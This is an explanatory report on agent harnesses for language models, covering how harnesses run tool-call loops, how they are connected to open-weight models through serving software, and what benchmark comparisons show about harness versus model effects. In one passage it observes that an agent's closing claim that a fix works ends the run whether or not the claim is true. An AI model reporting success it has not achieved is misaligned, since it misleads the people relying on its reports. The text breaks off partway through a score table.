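# How agent harnesses spread to open-weight models and small groups

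## What an agent harness is and how others come to have it

An agent harness is the software around a language model that lets the model act. It sends the model its instructions, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, returns the results and ends the run. A language model alone only takes in and produces text, but with a harness it becomes an agent, a system that can search a folder of code, change a file and run the tests. Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI) and Gemini CLI (Google) are well-known harnesses for programming. Many papers call the same layer a "scaffold". Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop of carrying out actions and returning results, but notes that companies use "harness" for everything that isn't the model.

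A harness is ordinary code, so anyone who has it can copy it, and many harnesses work with models that anyone can download. This is why some people think small groups and individuals are becoming able to run agents much like those of the leading companies.

### One bug fix, step by step

The web framework Django once had a small bug in its username check. The check used a text pattern ending in `$`, which in Python matches the end of a text but also the spot just before a final line break, so a username with a line break at the end got through. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces the fix, which replaces `$` with `\Z` in two places. An agent would reach this fix roughly as follows, using the mechanics of Codex that Bolin (2026) describes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*.

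The harness first assembles a prompt. Codex puts the user's bug report last, after general instructions for the model in use, a list of tools and their parameters, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, and the current working directory.

The model then produces either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command". Here the first tool call would probably be a search of the code for the name of the username check. The model can't run the search itself, so the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back, because the model keeps nothing between calls. A second tool call opens the right file, a third changes the two lines, and a fourth runs the tests. If a test fails, the harness adds the error message to the prompt too, so the model can use it in the next attempt.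 *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows a run that follows this pattern in Qwen Code, the harness of the Chinese company Alibaba.

The prompt grows with every round, but a model can only take into account a limited amount of text at once. This limit is called its context window and is measured in tokens, or word fragments. Bolin points out that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it answers the user. These can fill the window, so harnesses shorten the prompt. Once the token count passes a threshold, Codex replaces the history with a much shorter list of items. SWE-agent, an older harness, used a blunter rule. It kept the last five tool outputs in full and cut each earlier one to a single line.

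The loop ends when the model outputs a message with no tool call, such as a note that the pattern is fixed and the tests pass. It ends whether or not the note is true. Harnesses can also add other limits. For example, the developers of SWE-agent stopped any run that had cost $4 and submitted whatever edits it had made by then.

### What lies in the weights and what in the code

Ben Sghaier and colleagues read the source code of five open harnesses from five organisations and found the same ten parts in all of them. The Django repair uses most of these parts. A controller runs the loop, a provider layer translates between the harness and a particular model's interface, a tool system holds and executes the tools, and a context manager trims the context. A security layer determines which commands need the user's approval, a storage layer saves the session, and an interface lets the user watch.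 The other three parts handle extensions, configuration and messages between components. The parts vary greatly in size between harnesses. For example, Gemini CLI has 34 tools, while OpenHands CLI, a harness from an open-source project, has four by default.

The core of a harness can be very small. *A Visual Guide to Agent Harnesses* (Grootendorst, 2026) presents a teaching harness of about 600 lines of Python that turns Gemma 4, a Google model running on the user's own machine, into an agent. Harnesses for daily use are far larger, mostly because they must handle permissions, long-term memory and resumable sessions.

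In the Django example, the model's weights (its trained parameters) hold the knowledge that `$` has this quirk, a good guess at where the faulty check is, and the ability to write a well-formed tool call and use an error message. The rest is in the harness's code, including the prompts, which are plain English but ship with the program. Someone who copies the harness gets the code and prompts but nothing that is in the weights. Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, says that in many applications the surrounding system plays as much of a role as the model, and Grootendorst rates the harness's influence perhaps higher still. These are practitioners' judgements, and how much the harness contributes has to be measured.

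The division between weights and harness code isn't always clear. Developers reportedly train some models, including Claude and Qwen, for use with particular harnesses, so the weights come to encode behavior suited to those harnesses. Part of a harness may also run on a company's servers. Codex is open source, but to condense the agent's history, its public code now calls an OpenAI service whose own code isn't included. That service returns part of the condensed history in encrypted form.

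An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, whether or not its training data and code are public. Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran one, Qwen3-Next-80B, on their own server for 3,500 runs so that no provider could change the model midway. People can use a closed model only through the services of its developer or licensed hosts, so the developer can monitor, refuse or cut off users. A low-resource actor is a person or small group without the staff, money or computing power of a leading AI company. The term covers both a hobbyist with one graphics card and a university lab with a rented server, and the hobbyist may be unable to afford what is cheap for the lab.

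### Two benchmarks

Most of the evidence on harnesses consists of pass rates, meaning the share of a benchmark's tasks that an agent solves. Two benchmarks come up repeatedly.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a benchmark of 500 tasks that professional developers had screened for fairness. Each task is a real bug report from an open-source Python project. The agent receives the report and the code, and solves the task if its changes pass tests it hasn't seen.

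Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks, such as compiling a program, training a model or configuring a server. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task in version 2.0 comes with a written instruction, an isolated software environment, tests that check the outcome and a reference solution.

Scores on both need careful interpretation. The Django bug above is a SWE-bench Verified task, and when OpenAI gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash only the task's identifier, the model reproduced details of the bug report and the repair word for word. OpenAI also had engineers audit 138 tasks that one of its models didn't solve consistently, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but it has since estimated that about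 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken too. Memorised answers distort comparisons between models more than comparisons between harnesses running the same model, because that model has memorised the same answers whichever harness it runs in.

Terminal-Bench keeps changing. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* lists five versions between May 2025 and August 2026, each with 66 to 89 tasks. A score means little without a version number: Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, solved 83.8% of version 2.1 but 33.8% of version 3.0, according to Terminal-Bench's announcement. The leaderboard ranks pairs of harness and model rather than models alone.

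### From ReAct to SWE-agent

The loop of acting and observing goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Princeton and Google. It gave a large model a few written examples in which a "thought" in plain language came before each action, and let the model continue in the same style. For factual questions, the model could take three actions: search Wikipedia, look up a phrase on the page, or finish. This method reached 60.9% accuracy on a fact-checking test, against 56.3% for the same model reasoning without actions, but it did slightly worse than reasoning alone on a set of harder, multi-step questions. In a household text game and simulated online shopping, it beat systems that other researchers had trained for those tasks, by 34 and 10 percentage points respectively.

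Why ReAct worked is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the gains in tasks such as the household game to how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the task, and finds that interleaving thoughts with actions contributed nothing. This is a serious objection to ReAct as a theory of how to prompt, but not to the loop of reasoning, acting and observing, which Ben Sghaier and colleagues describe as the foundation of most coding harnesses today.

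AutoGPT made the idea popular outside research in the spring of 2023. It was an open-source program that put OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop and let the user give it a goal. Anyone could copy the code, but GPT-4 was available only through OpenAI.

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) then showed that the details of the harness could greatly affect performance. It started from the idea that a language model is a new kind of computer user, poorly suited to tools made for people. Its harness gave the model a file viewer showing 100 lines at a time, a search command that returned at most 50 results, and an editor that rejected any change with a syntax error and displayed the error. With GPT-4 Turbo, it solved 12.47% of the 2,294 tasks in the full SWE-bench. The best earlier system had solved 3.8% with Claude 3 Opus and 1.31% with GPT-4 Turbo.

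But that earlier system couldn't act; it only received some relevant files and wrote a patch. A better test of the interface is to compare SWE-agent with an agent that has the same model and a plain Linux command line. On a subset of 300 tasks, SWE-agent solved 18% and the plain agent 11%, or 7.3% without a worked example in its prompt. When Yang and colleagues removed SWE-agent's special editor, its score fell from 18% to 10.3%. Showing whole files instead of 100 lines lowered the score by 5.3 points. They also tried a search tool modelled on the ones programmers use, which steps through matches one at a time. The agent solved 12% of tasks with it and 15.7% with no search tool, because it tended to page through every match until it ran out of money or context.

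Later designers took other approaches, so there is no single design that everyone has to copy. According to *SWE-MILE* (2026), mini-SWE-agent provides only a command line, and Agentless replaces the open-ended loop with a fixed sequence of locating, repairing and checking.

### How a harness reaches other people

The oldest route is the published paper. ReAct's authors printed their prompts, and Yang and colleagues set out design rules along with their results.

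Others can get much more of a harness from open-source code. Google first released Gemini CLI, which works only with Google's own closed models, on June 24, 2025. Alibaba legally copied and adapted the code, and released it as Qwen Code on August 1, less than six weeks later. Qwen Code supports seven model providers, and since an early version it has also been able to connect to a model on the user's own server, so people can use it with open-weight models.

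Shared protocols make such moves easier. All five harnesses that Ben Sghaier and colleagues examined support the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting outside tools. Codex can also send its requests to any server with the same interface as OpenAI's.

When the code is closed, as with Claude Code, people have two other ways to copy the design. They can imitate what the product visibly does and build a clone, an open program made to reproduce a commercial agent's behaviour. Or they can work from leaked prompts and source code.

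The last way a harness spreads is through model weights. A harness records every tool call and result in a run, and developers can train another model on these traces. Yao and colleagues did this in 2022. On the two smaller models they tried, the ReAct style gave the worst results of four methods when they only prompted the models, but the best after they trained them on 3,000 successful traces. The smallest trained model, with 8 billion parameters, beat a 62-billion-parameter model prompted with any of the four methods. Anyone who downloads a model trained this way also gets some of the behavior recorded in the harness's traces.

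### The chain of claims

These routes show that harnesses can spread. Whether that puts capable agents in many hands depends on several further claims, and the SWE-agent paper already gave a mixed answer on some of them. The harness raised GPT-4 Turbo's score. It also worked with Claude 3 Opus, which solved 10.5% of the tasks. But Yang and colleagues found the performance of the open-weight models they tried, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, "subpar", and Llama 3's context window of 8,000 tokens was too small for the job. That was in 2024, and open-weight models have changed a great deal since. The full argument runs:

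1. Harnesses matter. With the model held fixed, a better harness raises the pass rate, a gain known as uplift.
2. They transfer, meaning that the uplift survives when the harness drives a model for which nobody built it.
3. Weaker models benefit too, and not only the strongest closed ones.
4. Copying a harness and running it, with a model inside, is cheap enough for a low-resource actor.
5. The lag is short, so that open systems match a given level of closed performance soon after closed systems reach it.
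6. More people can therefore do harm.

The sixth claim requires two things that the other five don't: that the skills these benchmarks measure are the ones a would-be attacker lacks, and that no remaining safeguard would stop the attacker.

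## Running an open-weight model in a harness built for another model

A harness can only help a model if it presents its instructions and tools in a form the model can use, and if the model writes tool calls the harness can carry out. Connecting them now takes only a few lines of configuration, but a small mismatch in format can still severely impair an agent, often without producing an error message.

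### How the connection works

vLLM is an open-source program that loads a model's weights onto a server and answers requests over a network. vLLM's *Claude Code*, a page in its documentation, explains how to run Anthropic's harness with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It works like this:

1. The user starts vLLM and names the model and a parser, which is the code that will find tool calls in the model's output.
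2. The user changes a setting in Claude Code so that it sends its requests to this server instead of to Anthropic. The server can answer them because vLLM imitates Anthropic's interface, the fixed format in which programs send requests to Claude and receive replies. Claude Code has separate settings for Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, and the user enters the local model's name in all three. It also needs an access key, but any text will do.
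3. vLLM turns each request into one long text with the help of a chat template. This is a short script, usually published with the weights, that inserts the markers the model learned in training for instructions, user messages and tool results.
4. The model continues the text. If the continuation contains a tool call, the parser extracts the tool's name and arguments.
5. vLLM puts these into a reply in Anthropic's format, and Claude Code carries out the call as if Claude had made it.

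The third and fourth steps differ between model families. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) reproduces a template for Alibaba's Qwen3. The template lists each tool in JSON, a common notation for structured data, and instructs the model to write any call as a JSON object between two tags. A call to a file-writing tool, for example, contains the tool's name, a file path and the new content. Mistral's models and IBM's Granite models open their calls with other markers, so a parser that looks only for Qwen's tags would miss those calls. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's *Tool Calling* has the user specify a matching parser and template.

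Other serving programs also provide an Anthropic-style interface. SGLang does so without any extra setting. So does llama.cpp, a program popular for running compressed models on personal computers, according to Hugging Face's *New in llama.cpp*. Many harnesses use OpenAI's interface instead. According to OpenHands' *Open Models Are Closing the Coding Gap*, every serious serving program supports that interface, so changing models only requires changing the configuration. Non-specialists can now set this up too. Meren Lab's *Agentic Coding and AI Synthesis for Life Scientists*, a tutorial from a microbiology group, teaches biologists to run open-weight models in OpenCode, an open-source harness, and requires only basic familiarity with the command line.

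Someone who uses a company's harness this way still depends on that company's updates. At one point, Claude Code's system prompt (the harness's standing instructions) began to include a code that changed with every request. Servers save a lot of work by reusing their processing of a prompt's unchanged opening, and the new code prevented this until vLLM worked around it. A post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Claude Code + VLLM on nvcr.io/nvidia/vllm*, describes a small program that deletes certain fields from Claude Code's requests before they reach the server.

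### A failed call and its repair

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, publishes a 4,000-request test that checks whether a server handles Kimi tool calls correctly. On Moonshot's own service, Kimi K2 made 1,286 successful calls and no invalid ones. When an engineer ran the published weights on vLLM, only 218 calls succeeded. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces the failures to three faults.

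One problem was how the model labelled its tool calls. Kimi K2 is supposed to give each call a label such as `functions.search:2`, with the tool's name between the dot and the colon, but it sometimes wrote `search:2`. vLLM's parser split the label at the dot, found no second part, and discarded the call, although the tool and its arguments were fine. The model had probably copied the short form from earlier calls in the conversation, which another system had labelled that way. Moonshot's service prevents this by rewriting all the old labels before they reach the model. Moonshot recommended that everyone else do the same, and the engineer also proposed a more tolerant parser.

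The other two faults were in the chat template, and one of them caused most of the failures. vLLM left out the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying. vLLM also converted empty messages into a different data type, which the template then printed into the prompt as stray code. Moonshot corrected the template without changing the weights, and the number of successful calls rose to about 1,000.

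More than 300 calls still failed, in part because the model called tools that appeared earlier in the conversation but weren't available in the current request. Moonshot's service blocks such calls by restricting which tokens the model can produce, and vLLM had no equivalent at the time. The same weights can therefore work better on the developer's service than elsewhere. In November 2025, Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier* compared hosts of a later model, Kimi K2 Thinking. All of the model's tool calls had a valid format on Moonshot's service and on Fireworks AI's, a commercial host, but only 95.5% did on SGLang and 87.2% on vLLM. At vLLM's rate, an agent that makes hundreds of calls in one task would have dozens rejected. Fireworks AI's *The Benchmark Gap* warns people who host open models not to trust a published chat template until they have compared its output with that of the developer's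 service.

### Other common failures

*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 255 bug reports in which a failure depended on both the model's output and the harness's handling of it. In 49 of them, the output wasn't in a format the harness's parser could read. Ten of these came from Codex and Gemini CLI, whose developers also make the models, and 39 came from LangChain and CrewAI, toolkits that people combine with models of their choice. In one LangChain case, a small open Google model replied "Assistant, how can I help you today?" without the ReAct labels that the parser needed, and the program crashed. These are counts of bug reports, not failure rates, but they fit the idea that models and harnesses designed together fail this way less often. Developers often fixed such bugs by making the parser more tolerant or by adding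 a reminder to the prompt.

A tool call can also have the right outer format but the wrong contents. *AgentEscapeBench* (2026) tested models on unfamiliar tools and found that MiniMax-M2, an open-weight Chinese model, left out a required argument 13.4 times per task at one of the harder levels. OpenAI's closed GPT-5 also made this error, 8.7 times per task at an easier level.

Some models don't call tools when they should. In *IntentKV* (2026), Mistral-Small-3.2 wrote a correct tool call when the question was short but made none on a set of long research questions, even when the prompt said it must search. A better parser can't fix this. *IntentKV* also describes a parser problem that is much easier to fix. SGLang's parser lost one model's valid calls because it was meant for a different release of GLM, a Chinese model family.

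File editing also causes problems. Gemini CLI's editing tool requires the model to quote the exact text it wants to replace. In a case Chen and colleagues describe, the quotation didn't match the file, so the tool returned an error. The model reread the file, made the same mistake and repeated this until it hit a limit or the user stopped it. Other harnesses take edits as a "diff", a list of removed and added lines, so a model that has practised only one format has to improvise with the other. Sending edits as JSON makes this harder, because the model has to write every quotation mark in the code as `\"` and every line break as `\n`.

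Reasoning text can also go missing between calls. Many models write out their reasoning before each tool call, and some work much better if the harness sends that reasoning back with the next request. MiniMax (2025) complained that OpenAI's widely used Chat Completions interface had no way to do this, and that many programs using Anthropic's interface, which does, left the reasoning out anyway. The company measured the effect on MiniMax-M2:

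| Test | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixing) | 69.4 | 67.2 |
| τ² (customer service with tools) | 87 | 64 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 44.0 | 31.4 |

The loss on bug fixing is small, perhaps because the code and test results already record most of what the agent has learned. On the other two tests, the loss is large enough to give a good model a mediocre score.

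Finally, the harness's instructions and tool descriptions may take up too much of the context window. Docker, which makes software for packaging programs, tells users who want to run Claude Code with gpt-oss to first repackage the model with a larger window. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) found that small Qwen2.5 models often returned nothing when the system prompt was long, typically because the prompt had used up the token budget or the output had hit its limit.

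Many such failures are hard to notice. The most common symptom in the reports that Chen and colleagues studied was a wrong result with no crash or warning (108 of the 255 cases). A user or benchmark publisher who gets poor results from an open-weight model in another company's harness may therefore blame the model for a fault in the connection.

### Tools and instructions that work across harnesses

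The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets people write a tool once and use it in many harnesses. The tool runs in a separate program called an MCP server. When a harness connects, the server sends a list of its tools, with each one's description and arguments. The harness adds these to the tools in the model's prompt, and when the model calls one, the harness forwards the call to the server and returns the result to the model. For example, Claude Code and Qwen Code can use the same server to search a company's database.

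MCP covers only the exchange between harness and tool. The model still has to write its call in a format that the parser can read, and harnesses differ in how they present MCP tools to the model. MCP lets people use the same tool in different harnesses without rewriting it, but it doesn't make a model better at calling tools.

Skill files make instructions portable between harnesses, much as MCP does for tools. A skill is a folder containing a text file, `SKILL.md`, with a name, a description of when to use the skill, and the instructions. The harness usually puts only the name and description in the prompt, and the model opens the rest when a task calls for it, which saves space in the context window. Moltchat Agent Commons' *interleaved-thinking skill (Agent-Skills-for-Context-Engineering)* reproduces one skill that explains how to find out why an agent keeps failing. A user installs it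 in Claude Code by copying the folder into the skills directory. Since a skill is mostly plain text, any model that can read files can in principle follow it, though the skill may refer to commands or tools that another harness lacks.

### Why the fit has improved

Developers of open-weight models now train them to work in many harnesses. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team did this for a coding model with 80 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. The team had a larger Qwen model attempt programming tasks in six harnesses, including SWE-agent, OpenHands, Claude Code and Qwen Code. It then discarded runs that failed or contained malformed tool calls, and trained the new model on the rest.

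Training on runs from one harness helped surprisingly little in others. For example, a model trained on OpenHands runs did poorly in SWE-agent, though one trained on SWE-agent runs did moderately well in OpenHands. The team therefore varied the tool formats too. It described tools in plain language, JSON, XML and the style of two programming languages, and added its own XML-style format, which lets the model write long stretches of code without JSON's extra characters. With the same amount of data, the model's SWE-bench Verified score rose as the number of formats increased. In a later stage of training, the team also penalised the specific tokens that made up an invalid tool call.

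The Qwen team then tested how often ten models followed the tool-call formats of five harnesses. Qwen3-Coder-Next averaged 92.7% and DeepSeek-V3.2, another open-weight model, 93.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 85.4% and GPT-5.2 49.3%, below every open-weight model in the test. A model's score could vary widely between harnesses, and GLM-4.7 scored 100% in one and zero in another. The test was run by Alibaba, which develops Qwen, and measures only whether calls are well formed, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.2 is a worse agent. The results do suggest that developers can train models to follow unfamiliar formats as a separate skill, and that the developers of some closed models have had less reason to do so.

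*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which the training system treats the harness as part of the environment. Developers can therefore train the model in a harness without adapting the harness's code. MiniMax says it has validated this design with hundreds of harnesses. The company also penalises badly formed calls and trains on runs in which the model uses skills.

Chinese developers use Claude Code to test their models. MiniMax ran four coding benchmarks in it for every model except GPT-5.4, which ran in Codex. On SWE-bench Pro, MiniMax-M2.7 solved 56.2% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 57.3%. On Multi-SWE-bench, which covers several programming languages, MiniMax-M2.7 led 52.7% to 50.3%. So an open-weight model can do nearly as well as Claude in a harness built for Claude. But these are MiniMax's own results, and MiniMax had replaced Claude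 Code's default system prompt, which removes one source of Claude's advantage.

OpenHands is more critical of such combinations. Its post cites engineers at Thoughtworks, a consultancy, who ran Kimi K2 in Claude Code and concluded that it wasn't the best harness for Kimi, although Kimi was cheaper to run that way. OpenHands goes further, claiming that "none of its tuning transfers". That seems too strong given MiniMax's figures, and OpenHands makes a competing harness. Still, the Thoughtworks engineers were using an older model, and a model without this kind of training could well work badly in another model's harness.

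Model developers also publish their own harnesses. Alibaba's Qwen Code, adapted from Google's Gemini CLI, was an early example, and Moonshot has released Kimi Code, a command-line harness for its models. DeepSeek followed in August 2026 with a developer preview of DeepSeek Harness. According to InfoQ's *The Open-Sourcing of DeepSeek Harness Opens the Door to Modular, Unbundled AI* (2026), it is open source and has a small core, plugins for the other functions, and a log that records every event without overwriting earlier entries. InfoQ cautions that adoption may depend on whether the plugins and interfaces stay stable. A developer with its own harness can design the tools and train the model together, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, and other people can copy the result.

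Serving programs have also become better at handling open-weight models' tool calls. Engineers from Moonshot and vLLM worked together on the accuracy of Kimi K2's tool calls (vLLM, 2026). vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) announced support for tool calls and reasoning output from Kimi K3, a much larger model, on the day of its release, July 27, 2026.

### Scores in one minimal harness

The best evidence that open-weight models can now use a harness comes from tests that run every model in the same simple harness. The SWE-bench developers do this with mini-SWE-agent in their "bash only" comparison. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, reported a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified. Among open-weight models, MiniMax M2.5 was one point behind, and GLM-5 scored 72.8%.

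Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, from a company that tests models independently, used the same harness and benchmark. Its last results, from September 1, 2026, are far higher:

| Model | Developer | Pass rate | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 97.0% | $1.29 | 9m 37s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | DeepSeek | 96.4% | $0.10 | 4m 00s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 96.2% | $1.15 | 3m 02s |
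| GLM 5.3 | Z.ai | 95.4% | $0.34 | 14m 01s |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 95.0% | $2.05 | 5m 56s |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 93.4% | $0.76 | 10m 19s |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 33.6% | $0.17 | 4m 16s |

Kimi K3 is open-weight, and DeepSeek and Z.ai have published the weights of earlier models. Vals AI has since stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores are so close to the maximum.

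Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 differ by eight tasks out of 500, too few to rank them. If the tasks are treated as a random sample, each score has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. MiniMax M2.5 also differed by eight tasks between two runs in the same harness, scoring 75.8% in the SWE-bench developers' run and 74.2% in Vals AI's, perhaps because of different settings. Technical faults can also affect scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks, equivalent to 3.2 points, because they don't run reliably on its servers.

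The top scores also look too high, because OpenAI's audit found serious faults in roughly 82 of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks in total, so it passed at least 67 of the faulty ones, unless someone has repaired them. By the same calculation, Kimi K3 passed at least 49. The most likely explanation is that the models remember some of the published fixes, as OpenAI had already found an earlier model did.

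A nearly saturated benchmark still separates weaker models from strong ones. gpt-oss-120b, the example in vLLM's instructions for Claude Code, solved only a third of the tasks, so a model that is easy to connect isn't necessarily a capable agent. When models solve the same tasks, comparing the resources they use becomes more informative. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost about a twentieth as much per task as Claude Fable 5, and Kimi K3 took more than three times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol. In *BUILD-AND-FIND*, Lin (2026) made a similar comparison for code written by agents. Other agents answered questions about the code almost perfectly, so Lin compared how much of the code they had to inspect before answering, counting only the runs in which every answer was right.

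Mini-SWE-agent avoids most of the compatibility problems described above because its only tool is a command line and it has no special editing format. Kimi K3's 93.4% therefore shows that the model can work through long tasks in a simple loop, but not that it would do as well in Claude Code. Harder tests also leave more room for differences between models. On SWE-bench Pro, OpenHands lists 80.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 62.1% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight result at the time. Snorkel AI describes Kimi K3's results on Snorkel's own, harder coding benchmark as "last-gen performance at low cost".

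## How much the choice of harness changes what one model can do

Mini-SWE-agent's scores are for different models in one harness. To measure what the harness contributes, researchers run one model in several harnesses. In side-by-side comparisons of working harnesses, pass rates usually differ by only a few points. But some open-weight models score roughly 10 to 36 points lower in a public harness than their developers reported.

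### What a fair comparison has to control

Two harnesses can be compared fairly only if they attempt the same tasks. Developers sometimes leave out tasks that won't run on their servers. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI used 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. A score of 70% on 477 tasks would be 67% on all 500 if the agent failed the other 23.

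Limits on tokens, steps and time should match too, because a harness may solve more tasks simply by letting the model keep trying for longer. The number of attempts should also match, since the best of several tries will beat a single one.

Even with one attempt per task, chance affects the score, because a model's output varies from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified tasks. An unchanged agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which pass through the benchmark they used. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine passes, and a 1-point gain about 36. Few published comparisons run nearly that many.

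Internet access can distort such a comparison even where memorised answers don't. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) at first let their agents go online. In 312 of 439 attempts with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent fetched the published fix from GitHub. Those attempts passed 96% of the time, against 71% for attempts that never used the network. Liu and Han discarded these results and blocked internet access, because otherwise a harness with a better search tool could have looked better at programming.

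Scores also depend on the adapter that connects the harness to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. Someone comparing harnesses carelessly could easily attribute that difference to the harness's design.

### Comparisons with the same model

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source harnesses: Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands. They drew 50 command-line tasks at random from eight categories of Terminal-Bench Pro, Alibaba's extended version of Terminal-Bench. Each attempt had a 15-minute limit. The three system prompts were nearly identical, but each harness kept its own tools and context management.

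| Harness | Pass rate, Qwen | Pass rate, MiniMax | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

The largest difference in pass rate is 8 points, or four tasks. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably consistent with the data, is 0 to 18 points. For four of the six pairings, the paper's breakdown of failures lists one or two fewer solved tasks than its pass rates imply, so the figures aren't exact.

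The roughly 40-fold difference in tokens is probably inflated. With Qwen, Goose's total works out to about 13,500 tokens per attempt, or 750 for each of 18 turns. Harnesses normally resend the whole conversation at every turn, and Liu and Han measured mini-SWE-agent's fixed instructions alone at about 800 tokens. Goose's total therefore seems to leave out much of the repeated input. Vats and Golev acknowledge that accounting differences may contribute to the gap. OpenCode and OpenHands, whose totals come from the same type of log, differ by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8.

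The harnesses also failed in different ways. Runs in Goose tended to stop when the model got stuck. Runs in OpenHands more often submitted wrong solutions or ran out of turns, and runs in OpenCode more often ran out of time. These differences matter to a user even when pass rates are equal, because a wrong solution that looks finished takes effort to catch.

None of these harnesses came from the developer of the model it ran. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) tested the common assumption that a company's own harness gets more out of its model. The study ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's agent software and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, then ran both models in deepagents, an open-source harness that works with many providers. There were 80 tasks, with two attempts at each. Sixty-one came from the private code of Arjmandi's company, and 19 were programming contest problems published after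 the models' documented training cutoffs.

Claude solved 48.8% of the tasks in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in deepagents. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in Codex and 54.4% in deepagents. Neither result shows an average advantage for the company's own harness, but the intervals are wide, running from a 10-point disadvantage to a 7.5-point advantage for Claude and from a 4.4-point disadvantage to a 6.9-point advantage for GPT-5.5. The tasks also weren't typical, because Arjmandi deliberately included all 24 on which the two models, each in its own company's harness, had disagreed in an earlier round.

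Claude's average combines two opposite results. On the company's code, Claude scored lower in Anthropic's harness than in deepagents (37.7% to 46.7%), but on contest problems it scored higher (84.2% to 60.5%). GPT-5.5 solved every contest problem in both harnesses, and its scores on company code differed by only 1.6 points. Arjmandi split the tasks this way after seeing the results, and there were only 19 contest problems, so the reversal needs a new test before anyone relies on it.

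The time limit affected the comparison more than the headline result shows. Claude hit the 20-minute limit in 32 of 160 attempts with deepagents, but only once with Anthropic's harness. Arjmandi graded whatever code existed when time ran out, and 11 of the 32 unfinished attempts passed. An earlier plan counted such attempts as failures, which would have given deepagents a score of about 43% and put Anthropic's harness ahead by nearly six points.

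Liu and Han's study is the most informative of the three because they repeated runs with nothing changed and compared the effects of switching harness or model with that variation. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. On the 45 hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks, repeating a run changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Switching harness also changed 13%, and switching model changed 26%. Four of the models also attempted about 445 easier tasks, on which Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points.

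One exception was Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, where OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points. This was probably because Claude Code prompted the model to continue when its reply hit a length limit, and OpenCode didn't. Thirty-four OpenCode attempts ended at that limit, and 33 of them failed. Another exception was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks, where OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points, though the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

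Other studies also find that the better harness depends on the model. *SciWorkBench* (2026) reports this for four models that attempted scientific tasks in both Claude Code and Codex. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), a DeepSeek model beat a MiniMax model in Codex but lost to it in OpenCode. That comparison used 45 SWE-bench tasks. Liu and Han calculate that a test of this size would detect a true 13-point difference between harnesses only about half the time, so some of these reversals may be chance.

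### Published scores that public harnesses don't reach

The differences are much larger when the comparison is with a score from the model's own developer. Mistral AI's *Introducing: Devstral 2 and Mistral Vibe CLI* (2025) gave SWE-bench Verified scores for two open-weight coding models from the French company. OpenAI did the same for gpt-oss-120b. All three models did worse in mini-SWE-agent:

| Model | Developer's score | Score in mini-SWE-agent |
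|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 | 68.0% | 56.4% (SWE-bench leaderboard) |
| Devstral 2 | 72.2% | 62.8% (Vals AI) |
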